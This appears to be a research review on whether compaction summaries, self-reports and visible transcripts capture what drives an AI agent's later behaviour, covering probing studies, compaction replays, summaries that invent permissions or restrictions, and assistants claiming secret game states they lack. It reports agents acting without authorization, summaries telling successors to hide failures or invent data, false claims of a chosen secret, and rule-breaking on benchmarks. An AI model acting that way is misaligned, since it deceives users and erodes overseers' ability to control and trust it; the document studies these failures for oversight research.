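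A linear probe found the altered sentence 99.1% of the time, and beat chance even in networks with random weights. The change is therefore easy to detect, and a model doesn't need a general ability to inspect its own processing to notice it. But *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that causally influence whether a model reports such a change and which position it names.

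Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether this is introspection. When they used only the prompt to push four open models toward a concept, the models often reported that someone had altered their activations. The models may therefore detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Similarly, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes how a model can appear to detect its own temperature setting when it is judging the style of the text it has just written.

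Reports like these could predict behavior even without genuine introspection. But a careful reader of the transcript would learn nothing new from a report based only on the transcript's style. For someone who has only the report, its predictive value depends on how much of the relevant history it preserves.

### A state that the report leaves out

A state can drive a model's behavior without appearing in its report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) found a direction in models' activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other feelings. Ferrara steered a model by adding this direction, or a similar one for sadness or fear, while it answered neutral questions, then asked it what had changed. Because steering changes the text, which can reveal the state, the model also answered in a control where it saw only the text it had written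 under steering, without the added direction. In the condition where Llama-3.1-8B named the injected pain most often, it did so in 4 of 120 trials with the direction present and in 3 of 120 from the text alone.

In all 17,640 of its reports, Qwen2.5-32B reported that nothing had changed. In another task, it could delete the user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and 16% to 29% with the sadness direction, depending on whether Ferrara had added an adapter that removes the model's trained denial of feelings. An observer who knew only that the model had reported no change couldn't tell the pain trials from the sadness trials.

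The model didn't report its state even though its activations contained the information. A linear probe could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the report began. After light training, the smaller models correctly identified the added direction in every new task. Reading the activations, with a probe or with a natural language autoencoder that turns them into text, may therefore reveal states that a model doesn't report when asked.

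But Ferrara put the state there directly. In ordinary use, any hidden difference has to come from the conversation, so researchers would need two ordinary conversations that lead to the same self-report but different behavior.

No published study appears to have tested whether the conversation history still helps predict a model's behavior once its self-report is known. Martorell used varied conversations but compared the models' self-ratings with probe scores, not with what the models did next. Kocielnik and colleagues measured behavior but did not vary the conversation before the self-report.

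Blandfort and Pawar came closest to testing this. They measured how much a model's self-report improves a prediction based on other models' behavior, and found that it adds almost nothing (a partial correlation of 0.04), or a little more when the model had seen the exact test questions (0.12). If the report were sufficient, other information would add nothing to it. Other models' behavior predicted much better than the report did, so these reports were clearly not sufficient for predicting in which situations a model would misbehave. But the study compared situations rather than conversation histories, so it doesn't show whether two conversations that end in the same self-report will continue differently.

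## What changes when a summary replaces the conversation?

Compaction allows a direct test of the replacement reading. A tester can save a session just before compaction, then continue some copies from the full history and others from the summary. If the summary is sufficient, both sets will behave alike, apart from random variation. Because all the copies come from one session, opposite changes in different sessions can't cancel out in an average.

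The copies of the agent need the same files as well as the same past. The leads a search agent has ruled out exist only in its context, but a coding agent's edits are on disk, so they survive compaction. *CompAct-Bench* therefore rebuilds the coding agent's files by repeating its earlier actions, without showing the agent those actions or their results. Any difference in behavior must then come from what the agent reads.

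### A decision that was not yet in the files

In the session that Woolford and Suzuki studied, a user complained that copying text from Pi with the mouse added stray line breaks and spaces. The agent worked out that an extension could access the object that runs Pi's interface and wrap its copy function, so that ordinary copying would give clean text. It decided on this approach in its reasoning, the text a model writes before its visible reply, but the context filled up before it had written any of the extension.

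The researchers froze the session and its files at that point, then continued the session with the original model, Qwen3.8-27B, using three compaction methods. Pi's default method has the model write a summary. The other two shorten the transcript by fixed rules. The extension pi-vcc keeps the most recent part of the transcript and a brief digest of the rest. Woolford's own method, transparent-compact-pi (TC), keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible prose word for word, and shortens each tool call to a short line. TC omits reasoning and tool results, but the agent is told what is missing and can use a tool to search the full record, including the reasoning.

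A run counted as keeping the decision if the code it had committed by the end of the turn changed Pi's own mouse copying. Three instances of Claude Opus scored the code without being told which method had produced it, and their scores agreed on every run.

| Model | What the agent continued from | Runs that kept the decision | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Full history | 15 of 15 | 100% |
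| Qwen3.8-27B | TC | 24 of 35 | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC without its guidance | 20 of 35 | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 | 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | pi-vcc | 12 of 35 | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | TC without access to earlier reasoning | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Pi's default summary | 0 of 20 | 0% |

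None of the replacements was sufficient for this decision. The full-history runs needed a larger context window, so they used a slightly coarser copy of the model's weights. That difference doesn't explain the gap, because TC kept the decision in only 7 of 10 runs on that same setup. TC gave the agent nearly the same text in every run, so random sampling now determined a decision that the full history had settled.

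After compaction, the agents could still read all the code they needed. Most of those that changed course did so because they came to believe that an extension couldn't alter Pi's copying. Five runs with Pi's default summary kept this belief even after finding the object that lets an extension alter it. Six of the 15 agents with the full history raised similar doubts, but all six resolved them and kept the original plan. The full history contained both the doubts and their answers, while agents working from a summary could easily rediscover the doubts by reading the code but didn't always rediscover the answers.

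### Two carriers of a decision

To find out why TC did better, Woolford and Suzuki removed parts of it. Without the guidance about what was missing, the agent kept its decision in 20 runs instead of 24, a difference that could be due to chance. The guidance did change what the agent looked for. With it, 8 of 37 searches of the old record were about the design or earlier decisions, compared with none without it.

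In the next test, the agent had the guidance again but couldn't access its old reasoning, the only place where it had explicitly stated its decision. It still kept the decision in 40 of 70 runs, compared with 25 of 70 for pi-vcc and Pi's default summary combined (p = 0.006).

They propose that a decision is carried both by its explicit statement and by the traces it leaves in later words and actions. Just after forming the plan, the agent had written that it would check how extensions connect to the interface, and it then searched the code for that connection. TC preserved that sentence and a short record of the searches. Of the 70 runs without access to the reasoning, 28 quoted or paraphrased the sentence, and 21 of those kept the decision, compared with 19 of the other 42. Agents that recovered the explicit statement usually followed it. In six runs under the full version of TC, a search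 returned the old plan. In five of them, the agent adopted the plan at once and kept it. In the sixth, the agent found the plan only after it had settled on something else.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't assign runs to quote the sentence or search for the plan. Runs that happened to be more careful might have been more likely to do both, and more likely to keep the decision even without doing either.

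None of the three methods produced a replacement for the history that explicitly stated the decision. A test that searched the replacement texts for the decision would have scored all three methods at zero, even though the agent followed the decision about twice as often with one method as with the others. A text can therefore preserve much of what drives an agent's behavior without stating it.

Pi's default summaries often stated the opposite of what the agent had decided. The model writing them had no access to the earlier reasoning, and 26 of its 35 summaries flatly stated that an extension couldn't change the copying. Qwen sometimes succeeded despite these summaries, and its success had no clear link to how negative they were. With GPT-6.1 Terra, every summary described the investigation as finished, 16 of 20 stated that there was no supported way to do it, and the agent abandoned the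 plan in all 20 runs.

These results all come from one decision in one session. The researchers picked the session because compaction had already gone wrong in it, and the best of the three methods was Woolford's own. They registered their tests in advance and scored the runs blind, which protects against biased scoring, but the case may still be unusual. The Terra runs continued Qwen's session, so they tested another model on the same decision. The results show that replacing the conversation with a summary can fail badly, but they don't show how often it does.

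In *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested whether an agent's recent behavior could predict whether a compaction would do harm. They used a much larger set of 590 compactions from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. They replayed each one from both the full context and the summary, and counted how many of the next actions failed or repeated earlier ones.

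The best predictor gave only a weak warning, ranking a harmful compaction above a harmless one 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even using the outcome of a second replay from the same point as the predictor gave only 72%. Much of the harm therefore varies from run to run, and a tester needs many runs from each point.

### Permissions that nobody gave

A summary can also fail by adding something false. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for permissions and restrictions in summaries that the record didn't support. Small open models worked on invented office and coding tasks, each with a hidden ledger of which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. At compaction, the model wrote a summary, and a fresh instance of it continued with only the system prompt and that summary.

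A program flagged suspicious summaries, and two instances of Claude read them. In one set of new tasks, they confirmed unsupported restrictions in 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's. Unsupported permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the summaries the program hadn't flagged. The judgments are also uncertain, because when Chu read 60 of the test items, 12 seemed to contain unsupported claims that the Claude readers had not confirmed.

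To test whether these false sentences affected the agent's behavior, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and continued it four times with each version of the summary. One version replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, and a control version changed other sentences instead. Chu measured whether the agent did something unauthorized in the cases with false permissions, and whether it asked for confirmation in the cases with false restrictions.

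| Summaries replayed | Original | False sentences neutralized | Control edit | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False permissions, two replays combined | 24 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 25 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| False permissions, later set | 17 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 12 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| False restrictions, development tasks | 251 of 256 | 151 of 256 | 251 of 256 | 179 of 256 |
| False restrictions, planned test | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 | 126 of 148 | 51 of 148 |
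| False restrictions, follow-up | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 | 123 of 156 | 55 of 156 |
| False restrictions, later set | 118 of 136 | 107 of 136 | 119 of 136 | 40 of 136 |

In the combined replays, neutralizing false permissions removed most of the unauthorized actions, while the control edit removed none. Chu decided to combine those replays after seeing the results, and all the improvement came from one model on four types of task. The later set is much weaker evidence, because the control edit reduced unauthorized actions almost as much as neutralizing permissions did.

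Many false permissions arose because the summary left something out. Of the 42 in the held-out tasks, 18 followed an approval that someone had later withdrawn, and only five of those summaries included the withdrawal. "Ben approved the rename at step 1" is true, but a reader who doesn't know that Ben changed his mind at step 3 will wrongly conclude that the rename is still allowed. Another 21 false permissions followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything.

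The evidence about false restrictions is mixed. Neutralizing them had a large effect on the tasks Chu used to develop the method, but almost none in the planned test on new tasks (p = 0.58). A follow-up found an effect (p = 0.027), but it was fragile, since leaving out either of two groups of summaries raised the p-value to 0.096. The later set didn't confirm the effect (p = 0.11).

Neutralizing the restrictions may have done so little because the summary also omitted information the agent needed. In most of the new cases, the agent had asked for approval to act on the wrong target and been refused, and the summary turned the refusal into a general rule. For example, an agent was allowed to publish to a page called "release-notes" but asked to publish "release notes for version 4.2". Deleting the false rule doesn't supply the name of the right page. When Chu wrote the true permission into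 the summary, including the target, requests for confirmation in the planned test fell from 126 to 43.

A summary containing a false statement can still predict what an assistant would do with its full history, but lead the assistant to act differently when it replaces that history. Suppose an assistant's summaries list an action as approved in exactly those conversations where someone has withdrawn the approval. An observer who knew this pattern could correctly predict from the summary that the assistant, with its full history, would not take the action. But an assistant with only the summary would believe the action was approved and take it.

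Some of the false restrictions probably began before compaction. In 46 of the 64 development cases, the agent had already guessed in its reasoning that the action might need approval. The system prompt contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one that limited the requirement to actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, the share of summaries with false restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while agents asked for approvals they needed about as often as before.

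Larger models may be less affected. The readers confirmed restrictions in 0.3% of the summaries written by Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, and no false permissions. Two other large models did write a few false permissions, but these led to no unauthorized actions. Chu's agents never saw the user's request again after compaction, which probably gave the summary more influence than it has in commercial products. Chu cites an OpenAI report of more serious additions during training, where summaries contained instructions for the next instance to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. People can only find these instructions if they can read the summary, and some services don't provide a readable one.

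### Why benchmark scores miss these losses

Benchmark scores can hold up after compaction because the agent rereads its own files, but real users add instructions as they go, and many of those exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues examined 44 recorded coding sessions between people and agents. A language model identified 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary preserved 218 of them (81%), dropped 48 (18%) and contradicted 3 (1%). A second, stricter model classified 24.5% as lost.

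Summaries lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could do or change. An agent that forgets which button to add may find it in the code it has already written, but that code is unlikely to contain an instruction to pause for review or leave a certain folder alone.

Better prompting may not be enough to prevent this. In the benchmark experiments, summaries dropped rules against cheating even though the prompt included a request for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The losses grew as each summary built on the last, reaching an average of 1.93 rules by the tenth compaction. Three short rules take up almost no space, so length wasn't the obstacle. Saving the full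 history to a file that the agent could consult didn't improve scores either, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it on one benchmark.

Scores can hide both missing rules and rule violations. Salle and colleagues found that average scores stayed roughly level as the number of compactions in a run increased. When they gave zero to every run that broke a rule, scores fell to 0.28 below the task average in runs with 32 or more compactions. But runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the model more opportunities to break a rule.

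It isn't clear that the missing rules caused the violations. In the benchmark runs, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped the rule and in 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In the recorded sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction, when the rule was still in the context.

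Dropping a constraint from the summary is therefore a risk, but it does not prove that the agent's behavior changed. The agent might have left the folder alone without the instruction, or ignored the instruction even when it could read it. Establishing the effect would require running the agent from the same point with the constraint restored to some of the summaries, much as Chu did with false permissions.

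### Training summaries to preserve behavior

Instead of listing what a summary must contain, a developer could train a model to write summaries that leave its behavior unchanged. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SuffiCE*, did this with two small models. When the context reaches a set length, the model writes a summary but doesn't use it yet. It takes three more turns with the full history, which shows how it would have continued without compaction. The training program then calculates how likely those same actions would have been if the summary had replaced the history:

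score = log P(actions | summary) − log P(actions | history)

If the agent opened a door, and the probability of that action was 0.8 given the history and 0.2 given the summary, the score is log₂(0.2 / 0.8), or −2 bits. A summary that copied the whole history would get a perfect score of zero, so the training also penalizes summaries longer than 512 tokens.

Averaged over many continuations, the negative of this score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the behavior with the summary departs from the behavior with the history. Averaging over histories as well gives a direct connection to sufficiency:

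average divergence = I(future; history | summary) + mismatch

The first term is the shortfall on the prediction reading. The second term, the mismatch, compares the agent's behavior given only the summary with its average behavior after all the histories that produce that summary. Neither term can be negative, so the divergence is zero only if both are zero. In that case, the summary is sufficient on both readings.

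The coding assistant described at the beginning asks before deleting 90% of the time after one history and 10% of the time after the other. If both histories produce the same summary, the first term is 0.53 bits. If the assistant asks half the time when given only the summary, it matches the average of the two histories, so the mismatch is zero and the total divergence is 0.53 bits. If it asks 90% of the time, the mismatch adds 0.74 bits.

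The training objective is therefore close to sufficiency in principle, but Xue and colleagues make several compromises. The score covers only three turns. Their proof that this is enough for the whole future assumes that, given the summary and those three turns, the rest of the history makes no difference, which amounts to assuming sufficiency for everything after the third turn. A rule about a folder that the agent won't open for another twenty turns may have no effect on the score, so the training does little to encourage summaries that include it.

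The score used in training also averages over the tokens in each action, which the proof does not, so it can reward a summary for changing behavior. Suppose that, after some history, the agent is equally likely to take a one-token action or a ten-token action. A summary that shifts those probabilities to 90% for the one-token action and 10% for the other scores about +0.3 bits on average, while a summary that preserves them exactly scores zero. The model is also rewarded when the task succeeds, and a summary can raise the success rate by changing what the agent does.

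The method improved performance. In ALFWorld, the household game, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 87.6% of tasks, compared with 81.0% after similar training that rewarded summaries only for task success. In ScienceWorld, removing only the new score lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average result from 85.1 to 80.7.

The trained summaries were also more selective. In ScienceWorld they contained only 6% of the three-word sequences in the deleted history, but 77% of those the agent reused in later actions. Without the new score, the summaries contained 9% of the reused sequences. The 77% figure may exaggerate how well the summaries covered what the agent would need, because an agent that can no longer see its history is more likely to reuse whatever the summary kept.

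## What does a deployed assistant carry forward without stating it?

Someone who has read every message in a conversation may still not know everything the model received. The agent that Woolford and Suzuki studied stated its decision only in its reasoning, which many products hide from users. A system prompt, notes saved from earlier chats and encrypted records of old turns can also enter the context without appearing on screen. The visible transcript is therefore only another summary of the history, and two conversations with identical visible transcripts can continue differently.

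An assistant can also fail in the opposite way, by claiming to be in a state that doesn't exist in its context or anywhere else. This failure is easier to observe.

### A secret that nobody chose

If a user asks an assistant to host Hangman, it will usually reply that it has thought of a secret word and show a row of blanks for the user to fill in by guessing letters. But the model starts each turn from the text it receives. If it never wrote a word down, or wrote one only in reasoning that the software then deleted, there is no secret word when the user starts guessing.

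Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model hosting the game can't answer consistently with a fixed secret word if several words are still possible and its context doesn't contain the choice. Suppose "planet" and "puzzle" both fit the game so far, and the user guesses A. The host must answer yes if it chose "planet" and no if it chose "puzzle". But the model receives the same text in both cases, so its probability of answering yes can't be 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The proof assumes that the host could have chosen either word. A host that used "planet" in every game could stay consistent without storing anything, because its weights would determine the word.

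To test whether each model had actually chosen a secret word, the researchers had a program play four turns against it and then copied the conversation several times. In one copy, the program asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, it asked whether the secret was one specific word, either the revealed word or one of four others that fit the same clues. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the rest. A second game worked the same way, with the model playing a patient who has a hidden condition and answers questions about symptoms.

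The table shows the percentage of 50 runs that passed. The retrieval column gives the best result from four systems that save facts from a conversation and look them up later.

| Game and model | Transcript only | Best retrieval system | All reasoning kept | Private notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 6 | 94 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS-120B | 12 | 14 | 82 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3-32B | 4 | 6 | 94 | 92 |
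| Hangman, Qwen3-235B | 12 | 8 | 98 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS-120B | 26 | 50 | 54 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3-32B | 12 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3-235B | 14 | 28 | 82 | 56 |

Most models given only the transcript failed almost every time. GPT-OSS-20B usually rejected every candidate, including the one it had named in another copy, while GPT-OSS-120B often confirmed several words in Hangman. The retrieval systems mostly did little better, because they save what appears in the conversation and the secret never appeared there. The 50% result for GPT-OSS-120B points to a limit of the test, since a model could pass without having chosen anything if the symptoms led it to the same likely diagnosis in every copy.

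The last column shows the effect of a private working memory, a set of notes that the user can't see. After each turn, the software has the model rewrite the notes, then inserts them into the next prompt. The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning took. They work because they make the choice part of the model's input. Letting the model decide when to update its notes was less reliable. Even with notes, Qwen3-32B did poorly at the diagnosis game, where it often gave the condition away, which counted as a failure.

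Private notes also make the visible transcript insufficient. GPT-OSS-120B's notes contained "planet" in one game of hangman and "puzzle" in another. If the user had guessed P and then S in both games, the transcripts would have been identical, each showing a P, five blanks and one wrong guess. But a guess of A would then get a yes in one game and a no in the other. If the two words were equally likely, the notes would provide one bit of information about the next answer that is missing from the transcript. Without the notes, the model had not chosen a word, so the transcript was not missing this information.

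### Answers that fit no number

Commercial assistants fail in the same way. On November 25, 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and all three ran the game without a stored word. Gemini's displayed reasoning summary gave the word as "galaxy" on the first turn and "jungle" on the second, when it used the new word to rule out an A. When the researchers asked directly, all three confirmed that they had no fixed word.

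*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) uses a game in which an assistant's answers can prove that it has no secret number. In Bulls-and-Cows, the host chooses a number with five different digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere. Only 27,216 numbers are possible, so a program can work out which ones still fit after each answer.

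In five games played on November 26, 2026, ChatGPT Voice claimed each time to have chosen a number, but between the fourth and seventh turns its answers had ruled out every possibility. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685, yet when the program guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were in the right place. At the end of four games, it named a number that contradicted most of its answers. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten. All of this happened with ChatGPT's saved-memory feature on.

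A host with no secret can still avoid contradicting itself. On every turn, it could pick a random number that fits its earlier answers and respond as if that were the secret. Its answers would always fit some number, so they would look the same as an honest host's. The fork test would usually expose it, because different copies would settle on different numbers. ChatGPT's contradictions therefore show that it also failed to keep track of its earlier answers. Occasional lapses add up over a game, and a simulated host that respected its earlier answers on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

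Kocakir and Ugurdag propose storing the number outside the model and having ordinary code score the guesses. Before the first guess, the software would also publish a hash, a string computed from the number and some random data. The user couldn't work out the number from the hash, but could check at the end that the revealed number produces it. The statement "I have chosen a number" would then describe a real state that the user could verify.

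### What the model receives

To influence the next answer, an unstated choice has to be stored somewhere, and the model's fixed weights can't record it. Servers save intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the same text, but Kocakir and Ugurdag explain that the text and the weights fully determine those results, so they can't preserve a choice the model never wrote down. Any other hidden state must therefore reach the model as input.

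Saved memory is a common source of such input. ChatGPT can draw on saved facts about a user and on earlier chats. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a memory file into the context, whichever comes first. The model also receives details such as the working directory, the operating system and the project's recent changes.

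Suppose two people have identical conversations with a coding agent, but one has a saved note telling the agent to ask before deleting files. When both ask it to clear out the old build files, the agent may ask for confirmation only from the person with the note, and the transcripts wouldn't show why. If only the first 200 lines of the memory file load automatically, a note on line 201 might have no effect, because the agent wouldn't receive it unless it opened the file.

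Tool results are a less obvious source of unstated information. A chat window may show only that the assistant searched a folder, while the model received the full list of files. Software can also do the reverse, removing a result from the model's input but leaving it on the user's screen.

### Reasoning as part of the state

Reasoning from earlier turns is often the largest hidden input. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested its importance by having gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint by updating four numbers over 64 rounds. The model called a tool for each operation and had to pass the right numbers from one call to the next. A run takes 196 calls: two to set up, three per round and two to finish. A model that got 99% of the calls right would complete only about 14% of runs without an error.

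With its earlier reasoning kept in the context, the model produced the correct fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that finished on one provider's servers. Another 71 runs never produced a fingerprint, although some were development runs that the researchers stopped. The result shows that the model can carry an exact state across 196 calls, but not that it does so reliably.

When Pai and Xian removed the earlier reasoning, the model's success collapsed. They then put exactly the same text back in the assistant's visible messages instead of the reasoning channel. The model still failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls, by repeating itself or finishing too early. They don't give a success rate for this comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

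Missing information doesn't fully explain the failure. The tool calls contain the four numbers, so the model could have worked out the next step from the calls and their results. Restoring the reasoning word for word in the visible messages also didn't help.

A chat model's input includes special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and the model's reasoning from its visible replies. Training can teach a model to treat the same words differently depending on how they are marked. For example, a model might treat text in a visible reply as a sign that it has finished working. This would fit the early stops, though the experiment didn't test it.

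The state therefore includes a text's role and position. Two contexts with the same words can belong to different causal states, so a tester who copies only the words may not reproduce the assistant's behavior. Similarly, a handoff summary may have a different effect as a user message than as the model's own earlier reasoning.

### Models that hardly need it

Two studies from November 2026 tested how much earlier reasoning matters in other tasks. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) continued agents' runs from the same point with and without their earlier reasoning. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents, removing the earlier reasoning lowered the share of fully correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points for all four models tested.

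In ScienceWorld, the text game about science experiments, keeping or removing the reasoning changed the scores of four Qwen3 models by at most four points, which could have been due to chance. A fifth model, gpt-oss-20b, solved 20 of 88 tasks without its retained reasoning and only 3 with it. Retained reasoning can contain mistakes and abandoned plans, so keeping it doesn't always help.

An agent's behavior can also change when its success rate does not. Qwen3-32B had the same outcome with and without its earlier reasoning in all 52 ScienceWorld pairs, but the runs without that reasoning took 1.94 times as much computation. Wisznia and colleagues calculate that, for this model, deleting the text made little difference to the computation needed to process an otherwise identical run, so most of the increase came from what the model did next. Agents sometimes restated plans that were no longer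 in their context.

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers always ran the two versions in the same order and didn't check that resetting a game restored exactly the same state. Two runs that both kept the reasoning could also differ, even at temperature 0, but chance is unlikely to explain losses on HotpotQA in all four models.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, used tasks in which a model makes software calls over two to eight user turns. They deleted the reasoning from earlier turns but kept all the calls and results. In a third condition, they deleted the reasoning from only the first 40% of turns. The table shows the percentage of sessions that succeeded.

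| Model | Reasoning kept | All earlier reasoning deleted | Deleted from first 40% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 | 14.7 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 | 23.8 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 | 39.2 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 |

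Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the three largest models have about the same number of parameters and one of them lost nearly everything. The visible calls and results were clearly not a sufficient replacement for the full history for Baichuan-M2-32B, but they were nearly enough to preserve the success rate for most of the other models.

R1-Distill-14B's behavior changed even though its success rate stayed below 5% in every condition. The share of sessions in which it repeated an identical call rose from 16.8% with all its reasoning to 66.4% after partial deletion, but only to 22.7% when all the earlier reasoning was deleted. If the loss of information alone had caused the repetition, deleting more should have caused more of it. Mixing turns that have reasoning with turns that don't may itself be disruptive.

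Qwen3's insensitivity to the deleted reasoning may simply be due to its chat template. Li, Jia and colleagues formatted the requests with each model's official chat template, and Qwen3's leaves out reasoning from before the latest user message by default. If that default was in force, the model received the same text whether or not the researchers had deleted the reasoning. Insensitivity on one type of task also didn't carry over to HotpotQA, where Qwen3-8B was among the models that lost correct answers.

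### State that users cannot read

Commercial services now carry some of this state in encrypted form. OpenAI's compaction guide, as of December 2026, describes a service that shortens a conversation when it reaches a chosen length. The service returns an encrypted compaction item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens, and the developer sends it back with the next request so that OpenAI's servers can continue the conversation. According to the guide, the item is opaque and not meant for people to interpret. The spring 2026 version of the guide, *Compaction*, described it in the same words.

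The item can also change which tools the assistant can use. Under the December guide, if a developer adds a tool partway through a conversation, automatic compaction saves the tool's description inside the encrypted item, so the assistant can keep using the tool even if the developer doesn't list it again. Compaction that the developer triggers manually doesn't preserve such tools. Two requests with the same visible messages could therefore give the assistant different tools, depending on whether an earlier compaction was automatic or manual.

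Anthropic's service replaces old turns with a summary that Claude writes. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, from spring 2026, this happened by default when the input passed 150,000 tokens, and the server then ignored everything before the summary. Developers could replace the summary instructions. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, which describes a version dated September 4, 2026, adds compaction on request, which lets a developer have the server summarize only the older turns and keep recent ones word for word, along with their reasoning if certain conditions hold.

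Anthropic can also remove material without summarizing it. *Context editing*, as of late 2026, describes options that edit the conversation on the server just before it reaches Claude, while the developer's copy stays complete. One option clears old tool results once the input passes a limit, 100,000 tokens by default. It keeps the three most recent results and replaces the others with a note that something was removed. Someone reading the developer's copy could therefore see file contents that the model no longer has. The server's response reports how much it cleared. If the developer also gives Claude a memory tool, Claude gets a warning before the clearing and can save important details to a file.

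Another option controls how much earlier reasoning Claude receives. By default, Anthropic's recent models keep all of it, but older ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, keep only the reasoning from the last assistant turn. Li, Jia and colleagues list Anthropic as removing old reasoning, which is now true only of those older models. The same stored conversation can therefore produce a different input when a developer changes models.

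Developers can't read the full reasoning they send back. According to Anthropic's documentation, each thinking block, which records a piece of Claude's reasoning, contains an encrypted copy of the full text, and developers must return the block unchanged. According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, people had been able to make Claude print its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a block, and some used that reasoning to train other models.

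For the newest models, the server therefore checks the conversation before each block. If the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message has changed, it returns an error, unless the developer has asked it to remove the affected blocks and continue. As of December 2026, the check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. For Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026.

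Reasoning can also disappear without an error. Anthropic's current *Preserved thinking* documentation gives the example of a developer who switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 during a conversation. Opus can't read Fable's reasoning blocks, so it answers without them. If the developer switches back, Fable can read them again. Blocks from some models also work only in the account that created them or a linked account. A researcher who receives a complete transcript from a colleague, including every block, may therefore be unable to reproduce what the assistant did.

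### What an outside tester can hold fixed

A tester who uses an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, controls most of the input. They can write the system prompt, choose the tools, simulate the tools' results and specify the model version. They can also keep an encrypted item constant, without knowing what it contains, by including it in every copy of a conversation. They can then compare how the assistant responds to different new messages after the same history.

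Changing the past while keeping the hidden state fixed is much harder. Replacing an assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", as in the experiment described above, changes the text before any later thinking block. On the Anthropic models that check for this, the server would either reject the request or remove the reasoning in those blocks, and if it removed the reasoning, the tester would have changed two things at once. Also removing the reasoning from the unedited copies would make the comparison fair, but the tester would then be testing the assistant without part of its normal input.

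A tester also can't compare encrypted items by content, because two different items may encrypt the same underlying state. The tester can replace the provider's compaction with a readable summary. UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the testing framework Inspect, describes both options. But the results would then apply to an assistant that uses that summary, and it may behave differently from the deployed one.

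A tester has less control in a consumer app, where the company writes the system prompt and decides what enters the context. Starting a new chat clears the visible conversation but not the saved memories. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that there is no public documentation of whether a voice product keeps reasoning between turns. If identical transcripts lead to different behavior more often than chance would explain, the tester has shown that the transcript isn't sufficient. Finding the hidden input responsible may require the company's logs.

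## Is the predictive state visible in the model's activations?

Researchers who run a model themselves can examine its activations as well as its text. The activations contain no information beyond what is in the context, but they may organize it better than the transcript does. If a model condensed its history into a compact internal state that determined what it did next, researchers could compare two conversations by that state rather than by what the assistant wrote about itself.

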